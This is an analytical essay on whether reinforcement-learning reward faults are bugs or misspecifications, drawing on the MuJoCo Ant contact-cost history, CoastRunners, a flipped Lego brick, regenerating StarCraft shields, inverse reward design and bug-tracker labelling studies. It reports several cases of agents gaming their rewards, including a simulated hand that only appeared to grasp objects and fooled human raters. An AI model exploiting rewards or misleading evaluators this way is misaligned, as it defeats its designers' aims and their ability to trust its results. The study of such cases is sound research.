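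In *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* (June 2019), pratikac reported that the contact forces, the last 84 of the 111 numbers the Ant observed, were always zero. Six of the 84 belong to the ground and are zero anyway, but the Ant was plainly touching the floor, so pratikac asked whether this was the expected behaviour. Another user found the same problem in Humanoid and traced it to MuJoCo 2.0. The change made the reward differ between engine versions, and the user asked, "Is it intentional?"

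The unedited reward code still squared the contact forces and subtracted the result, but the new engine supplied zeros for those forces. Whether that was intentional depends on whose intention the user meant. An engine's makers may reasonably stop computing a quantity that few people read, and if they document the change, the zeros are correct for them. But the maintainers of Gym, which then included the Ant, called the zeros a bug and decided to require the older engine.

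The users in pratikac's thread then disagreed about what the bug had damaged. One asked whether published results obtained with MuJoCo 2.0 could still be trusted. Another thought it was pointless to compare them with results from older engines, but still valid to compare two algorithms on the same engine. On this view the altered Ant was a legitimate task, and perhaps a harder one, because the agent had less information. In a separate thread, *[Question] Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, anyboby argued that the forces should stay the same across versions because they were part of the reward.

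Version 4 of the Ant environment switched to new MuJoCo bindings and made the contact forces work again, but by default it left them out of the agent's observations and the reward. The Farama Foundation's older documentation justifies this default with an experiment in which training went worse with contact forces than without them.

That experiment was flawed because its two sets of runs used different reward functions, as the discussion in Lightrun's *[Bug Report] MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default* explains. Only the agents that observed contact forces had the contact cost deducted from their reward, which could lower a 1,000-step score by as much as 39 points even if they moved identically. In December 2022 a maintainer agreed that the justification was wrong and apologised. He still proposed keeping the default, because agents had learned successfully without the forces,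 and suggested that a clear note in the documentation would make a version 5 unnecessary.

Version 5 of Ant always includes the contact cost unless the user sets its weight to zero. The Farama Foundation's announcement lists among its bug fixes a contact cost that was "previously always 0" and is "now calculated correctly". The Ant change log is milder, listing only that the reward now always includes this cost.

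| Version of the Ant | Contact cost | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3, older MuJoCo | Subtracted | Intended |
| 2 and 3, MuJoCo 2.0 | Always zero | Bug |
| 4, default settings | Left out | Accepted design |
| 5, default settings | Subtracted | Intended |
| 5, weight set to zero | Always zero | The user's choice |

An agent trained under the second, third or fifth row of this table gets the same reward, apart from version 5's separate fix to the bonus on the step in which the robot falls. The runs wouldn't match exactly, because the engines differ slightly and the agent in the second row also receives a long list of zeros, which carry no information. Nothing about the contact cost that reached the optimizer showed whether it came from a bug, a default or a deliberate choice.

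People's attitude to the missing cost term changed. The original designers presumably wanted the term, while the maintainers of version 4 accepted a task without it, first for a bad reason and then for a better one, so the standard for judging the task shifted from the designers' intentions to the maintainers'. The standard also differs between users. A researcher reproducing a result from MuJoCo 2.0 needs the zeros, and for that purpose an engine that supplied real contact forces would be faulty.

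### A failure of abstraction

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind argued in 2020 that simulator bugs matter even to people who will never use a simulator. Their example is a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. In their view, "the underlying problem isn't the bug itself but a failure of abstraction".

Krakovna and colleagues start from the fact that nobody can describe a task in full. A designer who rewards a robot for moving forward assumes things about what bodies can do, for instance that legs don't lock together and slide. Designers leave most of these assumptions unstated, and many never occur to them. If one is false, an agent may find high reward that the designer didn't expect. This can also happen outside a simulator. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a system for managing real traffic whose designers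 wrongly assume that the road network's routing software has no bugs or security holes. An agent that exploited such a flaw would be doing the same thing as the sliding robot. They conclude that the robot's task was misspecified, because choosing the environment is part of specifying a task.

Something like their imagined example has happened in real hardware, which strengthens the case for this generalisation. *AI Finds A Way* retells an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002, in which an evolutionary algorithm configured a physical circuit board. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, at 25,000 cycles per second. They had removed the capacitors that would normally set the rhythm, and their scoring function measured the output over periods of 2 milliseconds. Instead of oscillating, one high-scoring circuit used the tracks on the board as an aerial and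 amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to score well. The experiment involved no simulator and the circuit broke no law of physics, but the researchers had assumed that the signal would originate in the circuit.

To apply the argument to bugs and misspecifications in the narrow sense defined at the outset, we also need to distinguish the environment $E$ in which the agent trains from the environment $E_I$ that the designer had in mind when choosing the intended rule $R_I$. Suppose that the best behaviour under $R_I$ would achieve the aim in $E_I$ but is an exploit in $E$. The fault can then be correctly described as a bug in the environment, because $E$ should have been like $E_I$, or as a misspecification, because $R_I$ was the wrong rule for $E$. Knowing what the designer meant by the reward settled the question for Anna and Ben, but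 it doesn't here, because the designer meant the reward for $E_I$ and the agent trains in $E$. In practice, people often choose the description that matches the repair they made.

Krakovna and colleagues are right that a simulator bug can also be a misspecified task, but the bug can still be real and important. If a new version of a physics engine starts dropping every tenth collision, its makers should fix it, and it would be odd to ask thousands of users to redesign their rewards instead.

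If the StarCraft team never thought about the edge of the controlled area, $E_I$ doesn't cover it, so the environment can't depart from their intention there. The case can then be described only as a misspecification, unless some other author's specification covers it.

### Real mechanics as a standard

Faults in simulated physics seem identifiable without knowing what the designer intended. For example, anyone can tell that a ramp shouldn't pass through a wall. If real mechanics determines what a simulator should do, it provides a standard outside the code that doesn't depend on anyone's intent.

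This objection is strong. A simulator author who tries to reproduce how solid objects behave has adopted a standard that covers cases they never considered. The vanishing ramp is wrong by that standard even if nobody at OpenAI had thought about ramps in corners. The designers who rewarded moving "forward" had no comparable standard to consult when the robot turned round.

People don't regard a simulator's deliberate departures from mechanics as bugs. MuJoCo can apply a constant amount of friction to an object floating freely in space. Its developers acknowledge in the documentation that one could argue against allowing this, but they keep the feature for "useful non-physical effects", such as holding an object still until something pushes it hard enough. In hide-and-seek, an agent could lock a box in place so that no opponent could move it. This is no more physical than box surfing, but it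 was a rule of the game, and the hiders' shelters depended on it.

A simulator can also be wrong while obeying the laws of mechanics. Before version 5, one of Gymnasium's robots had a friction coefficient of 1.9 on its left foot and 0.9 on its right, and the Farama Foundation changed the right foot to match the left. Mismatched feet are physically possible, but these were a fault because whoever built the robot almost certainly meant its feet to be alike. The foundation says the Ant is 75 centimetres tall and weighs 911 grams. It acknowledges that these robots are unrealistic and that every release since version 1 has used the same models.

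The laws of mechanics also don't determine how closely a simulator must follow them. MuJoCo's developers regard their contact model and competing hard-contact models as different approximations to reality, each with strengths and weaknesses. The usual model of friction between rigid bodies doesn't even have a well-defined solution in continuous time (Painlevé's paradox), and it may have more than one solution when several contacts occur at once. Real objects don't have this problem because they deform. MuJoCo models only some of that deformation. In its simulations, a soft surface always recovers its shape before the next contact, however soon that comes. Whether this is an error depends on how much accuracy someone needs.

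Some environments are meant to match a video game rather than real mechanics. In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the game Doom, then trained an agent inside the imitation. *AI Finds A Way* recounts that the agent discovered a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting and even put out fireballs as they formed. The trick exploited errors in the network's predictions, so it didn't work in Doom. Nobody had written the imitation's rules by hand, so there was no faulty line of code to find. The fireballs' behavior was wrong because it differed from Doom's, and the researchers wanted an agent that could play Doom.

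Mechanics is therefore the same sort of standard as a published equation or the rules of addition. Its content doesn't depend on what any designer thinks, so it settles many cases that no designer foresaw. But somebody still has to decide that a given simulator should follow it, in which respects, and how closely. That decision is easy to overlook in the case of the vanishing ramp, because the wish for solid walls is so widely shared. It is easier to see in the case of the surfing seekers, because OpenAI's team had given their agents a force with no reaction and had been content with it for hundreds of millions of episodes.

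## Case reports: proxies the designer would have rejected

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the aim, such as game score for winning a race. A designer chooses it because it usually rises when things go well. A designer who doubts a simulated wall can compare it with a real one, but a proxy has no such original to be compared with.

In the cases below, the code rewards what the designers meant to reward, or very nearly so, but they would have rejected the rule if they had seen the behaviour it produced. If the rule they had in mind already excluded that behaviour, the code fails to implement it and has a bug. If they only wanted the agent to behave differently, the code implements the rule they intended, and that rule is a misspecification.

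### The boat in the lagoon

The agent that drove in circles in CoastRunners was collecting the game's own score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each circle to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

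The team intended to reward the agent with the points the game added to its score, and the code did this. They had assumed that the score "would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race". That is true only if a player has to travel round the course to hit many targets, which nobody had stated or checked. Suppose a lap offers 60 targets and the boat can hit three by circling in the lagoon for 5 seconds. After 100 seconds of circling, it scores as much as it would from a lap, and it can keep circling. *AI Finds A Way* suggests that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the layout had been slightly different or the course had no lagoon.

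Krakovna and colleagues call the points for hitting targets a *shaping reward*, a smaller reward that designers add to guide an agent towards the real goal. But OpenAI says the score came with the game. The game's makers designed it for people who already wanted to win a race, and OpenAI used it for an optimizer that had no such goal.

### The brick that turned over

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When the program rewarded only a finished stack, the arm never learned the task, because random movements are very unlikely to produce one. The team therefore added smaller rewards, including 0.25 for grasping the first brick, compared with 1 for stacking it. The program counted the brick as grasped when it was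 at least 3 centimetres above the table, which the team thought was "only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

While the team was designing these rewards, an agent earned the one for grasping by flipping the brick over. If the program measures height at a point on the brick's underside, turning the brick upside down raises that point by roughly the height of the brick, and the arm doesn't have to hold anything.

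Popov and colleagues blame "the wrong reference point on the brick", which sounds like a slip, as if they meant to reward a brick that was off the table but the code measured something else. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the same incident to a rule that was too broad. It rewarded the agent for the height of the bottom face, and a fuller rule would also have required the top face to be above the bottom one and the two bricks to line up. On this reading, somebody chose the bottom face on purpose, which is natural for a brick that has to sit on another, but forgot that bricks can turn over. Popov and colleagues knew their own code best, but their brief remark doesn't show whether someone picked the point by mistake or deliberately and then regretted it.

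In another failure they list, an agent that had grasped the brick wouldn't stack it, because it would stop receiving the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. The team had implemented both rewards as intended but overlooked the gap between them.

### Shields that grow back

In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, the stated goal is to maximise the share of battles won. The default reward gives points for damaging and killing enemy units, with a bonus for victory. Some units have shields, which absorb damage before health does and can regenerate when the unit isn't being attacked. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that the agents learned to spare enemies they could have killed, let their shields recover, and then damage them again, repeating the cycle.

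The rule makes sense if each enemy can absorb only a fixed amount of damage, so that every hit brings victory closer. The reward's scale depends on the same assumption. According to *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter version of the challenge, the program divides the reward by the enemies' total health and shields plus any possible bonuses, then multiplies by 20. The total reward for a battle should therefore fall between 0 and 20, but regeneration can push it higher.

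The designers knew that shields grow back, since they mention it in their paper, but they seem to have missed its consequence for the reward.

The same reward may also contain an ordinary coding mistake. *UneVEn* (2020) describes code that keeps rewards positive by taking the absolute value of the change in the enemies' condition, and suggests that agents might therefore earn reward when enemies recover. Suppose an enemy loses 10 shield points, regains them and loses them again. Before scaling, a program that counts damage gives a reward of 20, one that counts the net change gives 10, and one that takes the absolute value at every step gives 30, including 10 for the enemy's recovery. Nobody who set out to reward damage can have meant to reward the recovery, so that part is a bug. It is much harder to tell whether the designers intended a reward of 20 or 10.

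### What the designer would have said

One way to settle such cases is to ask what the designers would have said had they thought of them beforehand. This is their *counterfactual intent*. On this view, if OpenAI's team would have excluded circling boats, then the rule they meant excluded them, and the code has a bug.

Without some limit, this test classifies every fault as a bug and none as a misspecification. In the corridor example, Ben let his robot stop at cell 4 because he thought the charging cable reached that far. Had he known the cable's real length, he would have written a different rule, so by this test the rule he meant already excluded cell 4. The same reasoning applies to every designer, because a misspecified rule fails its designer's aim, and people don't choose a rule that they foresee will fail their aim. In the notation of the first section, the test replaces the intended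 rule $R_I$ with the rule that a fully informed designer would write, whose reward is $R^*$, so the misspecification $R_I - R^*$ is always zero.

A more careful version draws the designer's attention to the case without supplying new facts. Ben still believes in his cable and accepts cell 4, so his fault is correctly classed as a misspecification. But this version separates two similar exploits, both of which consist of hitting something, waiting for it to come back and hitting it again. OpenAI's team apparently hadn't noticed how the targets were laid out, so telling them about the lagoon would supply a new fact, and the boat counts as a misspecification. The StarCraft designers knew about regeneration and needed only a reminder, so their fault counts as a bug. This result isn't absurd, since Anna and Ben also differ only in what they thought, but it depends on background knowledge that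 the StarCraft team didn't use when they wrote the rule.

The answer also depends on how somebody describes the exploit, since two descriptions could fit the same few seconds of play. The StarCraft designers would surely have agreed that agents should sometimes break off an attack on a damaged enemy. They describe *kiting*, in which units make enemies give chase while staying far enough away to avoid damage, as an important technique, and it is the only way to win one of their scenarios. But they would have rejected keeping an enemy alive in order to earn more reward from it.

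People may miss a bad proxy even when they watch the behaviour itself. In a 2017 experiment described in *AI Finds A Way*, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated hand to grasp objects by having people compare short video clips of it. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object, and people approved. They would have rejected the behaviour if they had seen it from another angle. The team fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

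The answer also depends on which designer is asked. Krakovna and colleagues note that someone who uses a game to compare learning algorithms has no reason to mind a loophole, since they only want to know how well the algorithm finds reward. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for this sort of comparison, though the benchmark was about racing games. A colleague who cared only about the algorithm could have been pleased with the boat's behavior in the lagoon.

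Finally, a designer can reject a behaviour without rejecting the reward that led to it. The goal of the dungeon game NetHack is to bring an amulet back from the bottom of the dungeon, but this happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for doing so would learn nothing. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's score. *AI Finds A Way* reports that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition camped on the early levels and killed monsters. A researcher who had foreseen this might have disliked it but still used the score, for lack of a better reward.

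### Move 37

In 2016, DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played the champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo made a move on the fifth line from the edge that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's designers, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, the move surprised a colleague who was explaining the match to the others, and they debated its purpose for an hour or two. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals have since learned from its style.

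If someone had described the move to a Go teacher the day before and asked whether a good program should play it, the teacher would probably have said no, but afterwards the answer was yes. So judging a behaviour before anyone has seen its benefits would mean rejecting some of the best results of reinforcement learning.

Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped brick and Move 37 at opposite ends of a spectrum of surprising solutions, and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". Both solutions were surprising, but only Move 37 served its designers' aim, and that difference is objective enough for anyone who knows what the designers wanted. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, and the reward depended on winning, so the move needed no separate approval once it had helped win the game. Turning over the brick did nothing to build the stack that the designers of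 that task wanted.

Sometimes designers haven't settled on an aim. Diplodocus, an agent for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk, plays Germany as a naval power and leaves its western border weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop a related agent, says in *AI Finds A Way* that he would probably improve his average by copying this opening. He still won't play it in full, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he might otherwise have done well in. A designer with his tastes who had rewarded average results would have to decide whether they wanted better average results at the expense of such games.

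### Inverse reward design

An agent could try to infer what designers wanted from the reward they wrote, instead of asking them about each case. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent treat the written reward as evidence about the true one and interpret it in light of the setting the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She imagines dirt, grass and targets, and never thinks of lava. The reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of cells of each terrain. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice writes, $w^*$ the weights that express what she really wants, and $\tilde M$ the setting she imagines. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature counts of the paths that her written weights would produce in $\tilde M$. The agent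 assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*} \cdot \tilde\phi\right)$$

In words, designers are more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour they would like in the setting they have in mind. The number $\beta$ expresses how good they are at this. Bayes' rule then gives the agent's beliefs about the true weights:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{*} \cdot \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

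Here $P(w^*)$ is what the agent believed beforehand, and $\tilde Z(w^*)$ adds up the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written.

Alice's imagined setting has no lava, so the lava count in $\tilde\phi$ is zero and the true weight on lava is multiplied by zero. Weights of −10, 0 and +10 therefore fit her written reward equally well. The lava weight is also multiplied by zero for every alternative counted in $\tilde Z$, so the agent's beliefs about lava don't change, although it does learn that Alice dislikes grass.

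If the agent regards lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 as equally likely and plans for the average, it will treat lava as harmless and drive through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent plan for the worst weight among its samples, so it treats lava as −10 and goes around.

The experiments used small maps, with 70% dirt and 30% grass in training and 5% lava added in testing. In the simpler experiments the agent had a separate indicator for lava, and in the harder ones it had only 50 raw measurements, which the designer had never connected with lava. An agent that took the written reward literally often drove into lava, while the inverse reward design agent mostly avoided it. Both did worse when a classifier trained on the three familiar terrains (dirt, grass and target) first labelled every cell. The classifier could mistake lava for a target, which misled the literal agent.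 The inverse reward design agent had a harder inference to make because it had to reason about paths planned over the classifier's labels instead of the raw measurements.

The method infers what the designer wants, but like the corrupt-reward model in the formal argument, it doesn't represent the intended rule. Suppose one designer meant to give lava a weight of −10 and dropped the minus sign, while another never thought of lava and left its weight at 0. Their programs produce the same behaviour in a setting without lava, so $\tilde\phi$ is the same and the agent forms the same beliefs. The agent is protected against both the bug and the misspecification, but it can't distinguish between them.

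CoastRunners is harder for the method to handle, because the lagoon was on the course from the start. If the agent takes the real course as $\tilde M$, the written reward produces circling there, and the agent will conclude that OpenAI probably likes circling. It avoids this conclusion only if $\tilde M$ is the course as the team pictured it, where a high score went with finishing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the racing game in roughly this way, as a case where points go with winning when the designer writes the reward but stop doing so later. But somebody has to tell the agent what the designer pictured, and a designer who could describe that picture accurately might have noticed what it left out.

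*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes the simpler assumption that, once the true reward is fixed, the written reward is statistically independent of the environment in which the agent will act. This fits a team that adopts a score without studying the course. An agent can infer less from it, because the assumption alone doesn't indicate where the designer was paying attention.

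A cautious agent that avoids whatever its designer never considered will also avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and they expect that the agent will need to ask its designer follow-up questions.

### Expectation alignment

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) judge a reward by the behaviour its designer expects from it. An expectation sets a limit on how often the agent visits certain states. For example, the frequency must be zero for lava and above zero for the target. The designer also has beliefs about how the world works and what the agent will do given a particular reward.

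A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy the designer thinks the agent might choose would meet the designer's expectations in the world as the designer believes it to be. A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if some policy that is optimal in the real world breaks at least one of those expectations.

These definitions distinguish Anna's case from Ben's, which inverse reward design could not do. If Anna reads her `<=` program correctly, she will predict that the robot stops at cell 4, short of the charger. Her program is therefore not human-sufficient and falls outside the definition of misspecification. Ben reads the same program and is satisfied, because he believes the corridor is laid out so that a robot at cell 4 can charge. His reward is human-sufficient and misspecified. Mechergui and Sreedharan explicitly set aside bugs in reward code. The boat's reward also counts as misspecified,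 since OpenAI's team expected that an agent chasing the score would race.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also prove that sometimes no reward function works. Suppose an agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and its supervisor mixes up which is which. A reward that makes the agent press the switch the supervisor trusts will lead to the unsafe state, while a reward that makes it press the other switch will look wrong to the supervisor. They take this as an argument against inverse reward design, which looks for a single true reward that holds in both the imagined world and the real one.

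The example works only if the program rewards pressing switches. If it can reward reaching the safe state, one rule is enough, because the agent ends up where the supervisor wanted even when it presses the switch the supervisor didn't predict. The theorem still holds, because in some worlds nothing the agent does could meet the expectations. But the example mainly shows the danger of rewarding means instead of outcomes. Ben rewarded a position in the corridor. If he had rewarded current reaching the battery, his mistake about the cable would have done no harm. However, rewards for outcomes alone can be very hard to learn from, as the robot arm showed.

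Mechergui and Sreedharan also built an agent that works backwards from the reward to the states its designer might want it to visit or avoid, and asks questions when it can't satisfy all of these possible expectations. On five kinds of small grid, with designers who were slightly wrong about the layout, it averaged between 1.4 and 14.25 questions and violated no expectations. A version of inverse reward design violated about one to six on average. The comparison favors the new agent, because it could question a simulated user who always knew the answer, while the version of inverse reward design couldn't ask anything and skipped the original method's inference about the true reward.

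Mechergui and Sreedharan's definitions need a user with a settled set of expectations, and that user is the weak point here, though they don't claim that people carry a list of numerical limits in their heads. They observe that designers may leave out states they wrongly think impossible, as Popov's team did with a brick that counted as lifted without being held. Kripke's sceptic raised the question of whether there is a settled expectation about a case nobody has considered.

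In *RDA* (2026), the designer supplies an instruction, such as a text or a video, and the system searches for a reward function. The best reward is the one whose trained agent behaves most like the instruction, as measured by a separate score. Nobody has to have a particular rule in mind for the reward. If nobody does, the reward can still fit the instruction badly, but it can't contain a bug in the sense of departing from a rule its designer meant. The instruction and the score still express the designer's intent, and both can be wrong.

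### Asking about the rule first

The human-sufficient reward suggests a better test than counterfactual intent. Before the designers learn of the exploit, they hear a plain-language description of the rule their code implements. If they object to the rule itself, the code has a bug. If they accept the rule and object only when they learn what it leads to, the reward is misspecified. This test classifies Ben's case correctly and allows for both faults.

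| Case | Rule as read back | Likely reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | Pay whatever the game adds to the score | Yes | Misspecification |
| Brick | Pay when a point on the underside is high enough | No, the whole brick has to be off the table | Probably a bug |
| Absolute value | Pay when enemies lose shields and when they regain them | No | Bug |
| Regrown shields | Pay for every shield point lost, including points that have grown back | Unclear | Neither, strictly |

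The replies are guesses based on what the designers wrote, mostly after the event. The reply in the brick case is the least certain of the first three, because anyone who accepts Krakovna and colleagues' account will think the team would have said yes.

Asking whether the designers would have rejected the rule does not settle the case of the regrown shields. Read back to them as "reward damage", the rule would have seemed fine. Adding "including to points that have grown back" would make a designer hesitate, but those words already reveal half the exploit. The stated rule rewards damage, and hitting a regrown shield is damage, but the scale from 0 to 20 makes sense only if each point counts once. Quite possibly the designers had never chosen between these readings. If so, it is not true that the code departs from what they meant, or that it follows what they meant.

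Designer intent therefore determines how to classify a case when the designers had decided what the rule rewards there, either by considering the case or by adopting a definition that covers it, as OpenAI did when it used the game's score as the reward. A definition can cover cases that nobody has pictured, which is why the boat is easier to classify than the shields. When the designers had only a phrase such as "damage dealt", and the phrase can reasonably be read both ways, their intent doesn't determine the classification. They can still call the agents' behaviour useless to them and change the program.

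## Observation: how people sort faults in practice

People who keep bug trackers or collections of exploits have to classify every case, including cases like the regrown shields. They seldom know exactly what the designer intended, so they use other evidence. Often the best evidence they have is a record of the change that fixed the problem.

### Sorting by repair

*AI Finds A Way* collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 supplied by scientists for the collection and the rest taken from their interviews and publications. The chapter on reward hacking divides its cases into flawed rewards and flawed environments. Either kind of flaw can be a bug or a misspecification, so this division doesn't separate the two. For example, OpenAI's flipped sign and the boat's score were both faults in a reward, but only the flipped sign was a bug.

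Designers generally correct a flawed reward by changing what they reward, and a flawed environment by fixing a bug or enforcing a rule they had left unstated. Since the reward and the environment specify the task together, *AI Finds A Way* calls the boundary between these two groups of faults "necessarily fuzzy".

In doubtful cases, the collection classifies a fault by how it was fixed. It acknowledges that the hiders who ran away forever behind a wall could easily have gone under flawed rewards, but it lists them under flawed environments because the researchers changed both the reward and the environment. (It isn't obvious why changing both should count as a repair to the environment.) The StarCraft agents that left the controlled area are in the same group because the team changed what happened at the boundary. If the team had instead penalised the agents whenever the game's own AI took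 over, the collection would have filed the same behaviour under flawed rewards.

The collection doesn't apply this test consistently. It lists the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp objects under flawed rewards, although the team's fix was to add visual cues to the scene. This choice is defensible because people's judgments were the reward and the cues improved those judgments. But on that defense, the fix alone doesn't determine the category.

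One exploit can also have several possible repairs. A developer named Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike those it had seen before. The agent got outdoors, then stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, which puts the fault in the reward. Freezing the animations would have put the fault in the environment. *AI Finds A Way* points out that the trap would also have disappeared if the agent had detected only that flowers were present, without seeing their exact pixels. That repair would have put the fault in the agent's observations.

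Sorting faults by repair is easier to check than sorting them by intent. In an open project, anyone can look up a code change and see when it was made and which file it affected. But a team needs to know what is wrong before it chooses a repair, so sorting by repair comes too late to guide that choice.

People's choice of repair also depends on how hard each one is to make. Suppose Anna can't edit her reward program because other teams use it. She can leave `distance <= 1` alone and set the target's position to cell 6, just beyond the end of the corridor. The robot will then earn a reward only in cell 5 and will stop at the charger. If we classified the fault by its repair, we would place it in the environment's settings, although the typo is still in the reward program. Similarly, Windows 95 included a special check to work around a bug in one application.

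The repair helps even less in separating bugs from misspecifications. Once Ben has measured his cable, he may delete the same character as Anna, but for a different reason. A note attached to the edit might read "fix typo" or "cable shorter than we thought", but anyone who sorts the two cases by these notes is relying on evidence of intent.

### What a bug tracker calls a bug

Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, tested how reliably people label faults in ordinary software. They spent 725 hours rereading 7,401 reports that five open-source Java projects had marked as fixed and comparing each report's label with the work that resolved it.

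They concluded that 33.8% of the reports filed as bugs were something else: 9.0% asked for improvements, 5.1% concerned documentation, 3.9% asked for new features, 2.8% led only to reorganising the code, and 13.0% concerned other matters, such as tests or changes to a specification. Four of their examples show how the work done on a report determined its label.

| Report | Filed as | What resolved it | New label |
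|---|---|---|---|
| Tomcat fails on pages reached through symbolic links | Feature request | One line that handles file paths differently | Bug |
| A problem in Lucene | Bug | A new versioning mechanism | Feature request |
| Jackrabbit may use too much memory when fetching a lot of data | Bug | A new algorithm that needs less memory | Improvement |
| Tomcat ignores a setting | Bug | A corrected spelling in the documentation | Documentation |

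Even if the developers in the last case had made Tomcat accept the spelling in the documentation, the report wouldn't have counted as a bug, because Herzig and colleagues class a change that brings an existing feature into line with its specification or documentation as an improvement. This is nearly the reverse of the definition of a bug used here. However, they count every report of a "null pointer exception" as a bug. This error occurs when a program tries to use an object that isn't there.

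Herzig and colleagues' most general rule is that a report describes a bug if the discussion concludes that the code's behaviour had to change "to perform a corrective maintenance task". "Corrective" implies that the old behaviour was wrong. They relied on the developers' discussion to establish this, so their method uses the developers' judgment as well as the repair.

They applied their rules fairly consistently. The first author read every report and thought 3,093 had the wrong label. The second author relabelled those without seeing the first author's choices, and the two disagreed on 340, or 11%. But the second author knew that the first doubted all of these labels, and nobody checked the labels the first author had accepted. If no rule applied and the code change didn't clarify the problem, they kept the original label.

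The 33.8% is best understood as the rate at which the labels chosen by the people who filed the reports differed from those assigned under one set of rules. Herzig and colleagues acknowledge that different rules would have given different results. They suspect the main cause is that users and developers see problems differently. Users tend to report a bug whenever software disappoints them or doesn't match its documentation, and developers, who know what work the problem required, rarely change the label afterwards. "Bug" is also the default label in many trackers.

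The labels a tracker offers also affect how people classify reports. Two of the projects used a tracker that by default offered few labels besides "bug" and "feature request", and Herzig and colleagues relabelled 57% and 60% of those projects' feature requests. In the three projects with a longer list of labels, they relabelled between 0 and 9%.

The study supports the claim that people judge software by some standard outside the code. It gives less support to the claim that this standard is the designer's intent, because many people who filed reports judged the software by their own expectations.

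### Taxonomies of reinforcement learning faults

Software engineers have also classified faults in programs that train agents. In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) examined 761 questions and problem reports from Stack Overflow and GitHub, and arrived at 27 faults of 11 types. For example, an agent may never try random actions, or a program may fail to detect that an episode has ended. None of the types concerns what rewards the reward program assigns. The closest is a failure to move the environment forward and collect the reward for that step.

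Nikanjam and colleagues left out both reward bugs and reward misspecifications, but for different reasons. They excluded common programming errors, which presumably include a flipped sign or `<=` typed for `<`, because any program can contain them. They then surveyed 19 developers and researchers, three of whom raised problems with how people define the task, including its reward function. Nikanjam and colleagues excluded these problems too, replying that they "are not directly related to faults" in such programs. The two exclusions follow the line between bugs and misspecifications quite closely, although nobody had set out to draw it.

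Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, built a larger taxonomy from 2,787 posts that does include a category for reward functions. The category includes rewards that come too rarely for the agent to learn from, rewards that don't account for everything the agent might do, and a "suboptimal reward function", as when a developer has trouble choosing how heavily to weigh a four-legged robot's speed against vibration and energy use. But Thomas and colleagues also left out generic coding errors, so their taxonomy covers badly chosen rewards but has little room for wrongly coded ones.

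People describe many reward faults by their effect on learning, which is a different standard from whether the reward matches the designer's aim. The agent in CoastRunners learned very effectively, but it learned to drive in circles instead of finishing the race.

One fault in the category can be identified mathematically. To guide an agent, designers sometimes give each state $s$ a *potential* $\Phi(s)$ and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the additions over an episode of $T$ steps sum to

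$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, this sum depends only on the starting state, and the agent can't increase it. If the program gives some final states a positive potential, the agent can gain by ending the episode in one of them. Thomas and colleagues list a nonzero final potential as a fault. Anyone who knows the formula can spot it without asking the designer, if the designer wanted the additions to leave the best behaviour unchanged.

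Thomas and colleagues also measured how well they agreed on the labels. Two of them labelled each post, choosing an existing label or inventing a new one. Their agreement was 0.546 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff recommends rejecting data with a reliability below 0.667. After each pair met to settle its differences, agreement rose to 0.926.

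The lower figure shows that experts can disagree a good deal even when they have the post and, for questions, the answer the asker accepted. It covers every kind of fault, so it doesn't show that faults in rewards are especially hard to label. The higher figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because colleagues who discuss a case until they agree may be settling on a convention.

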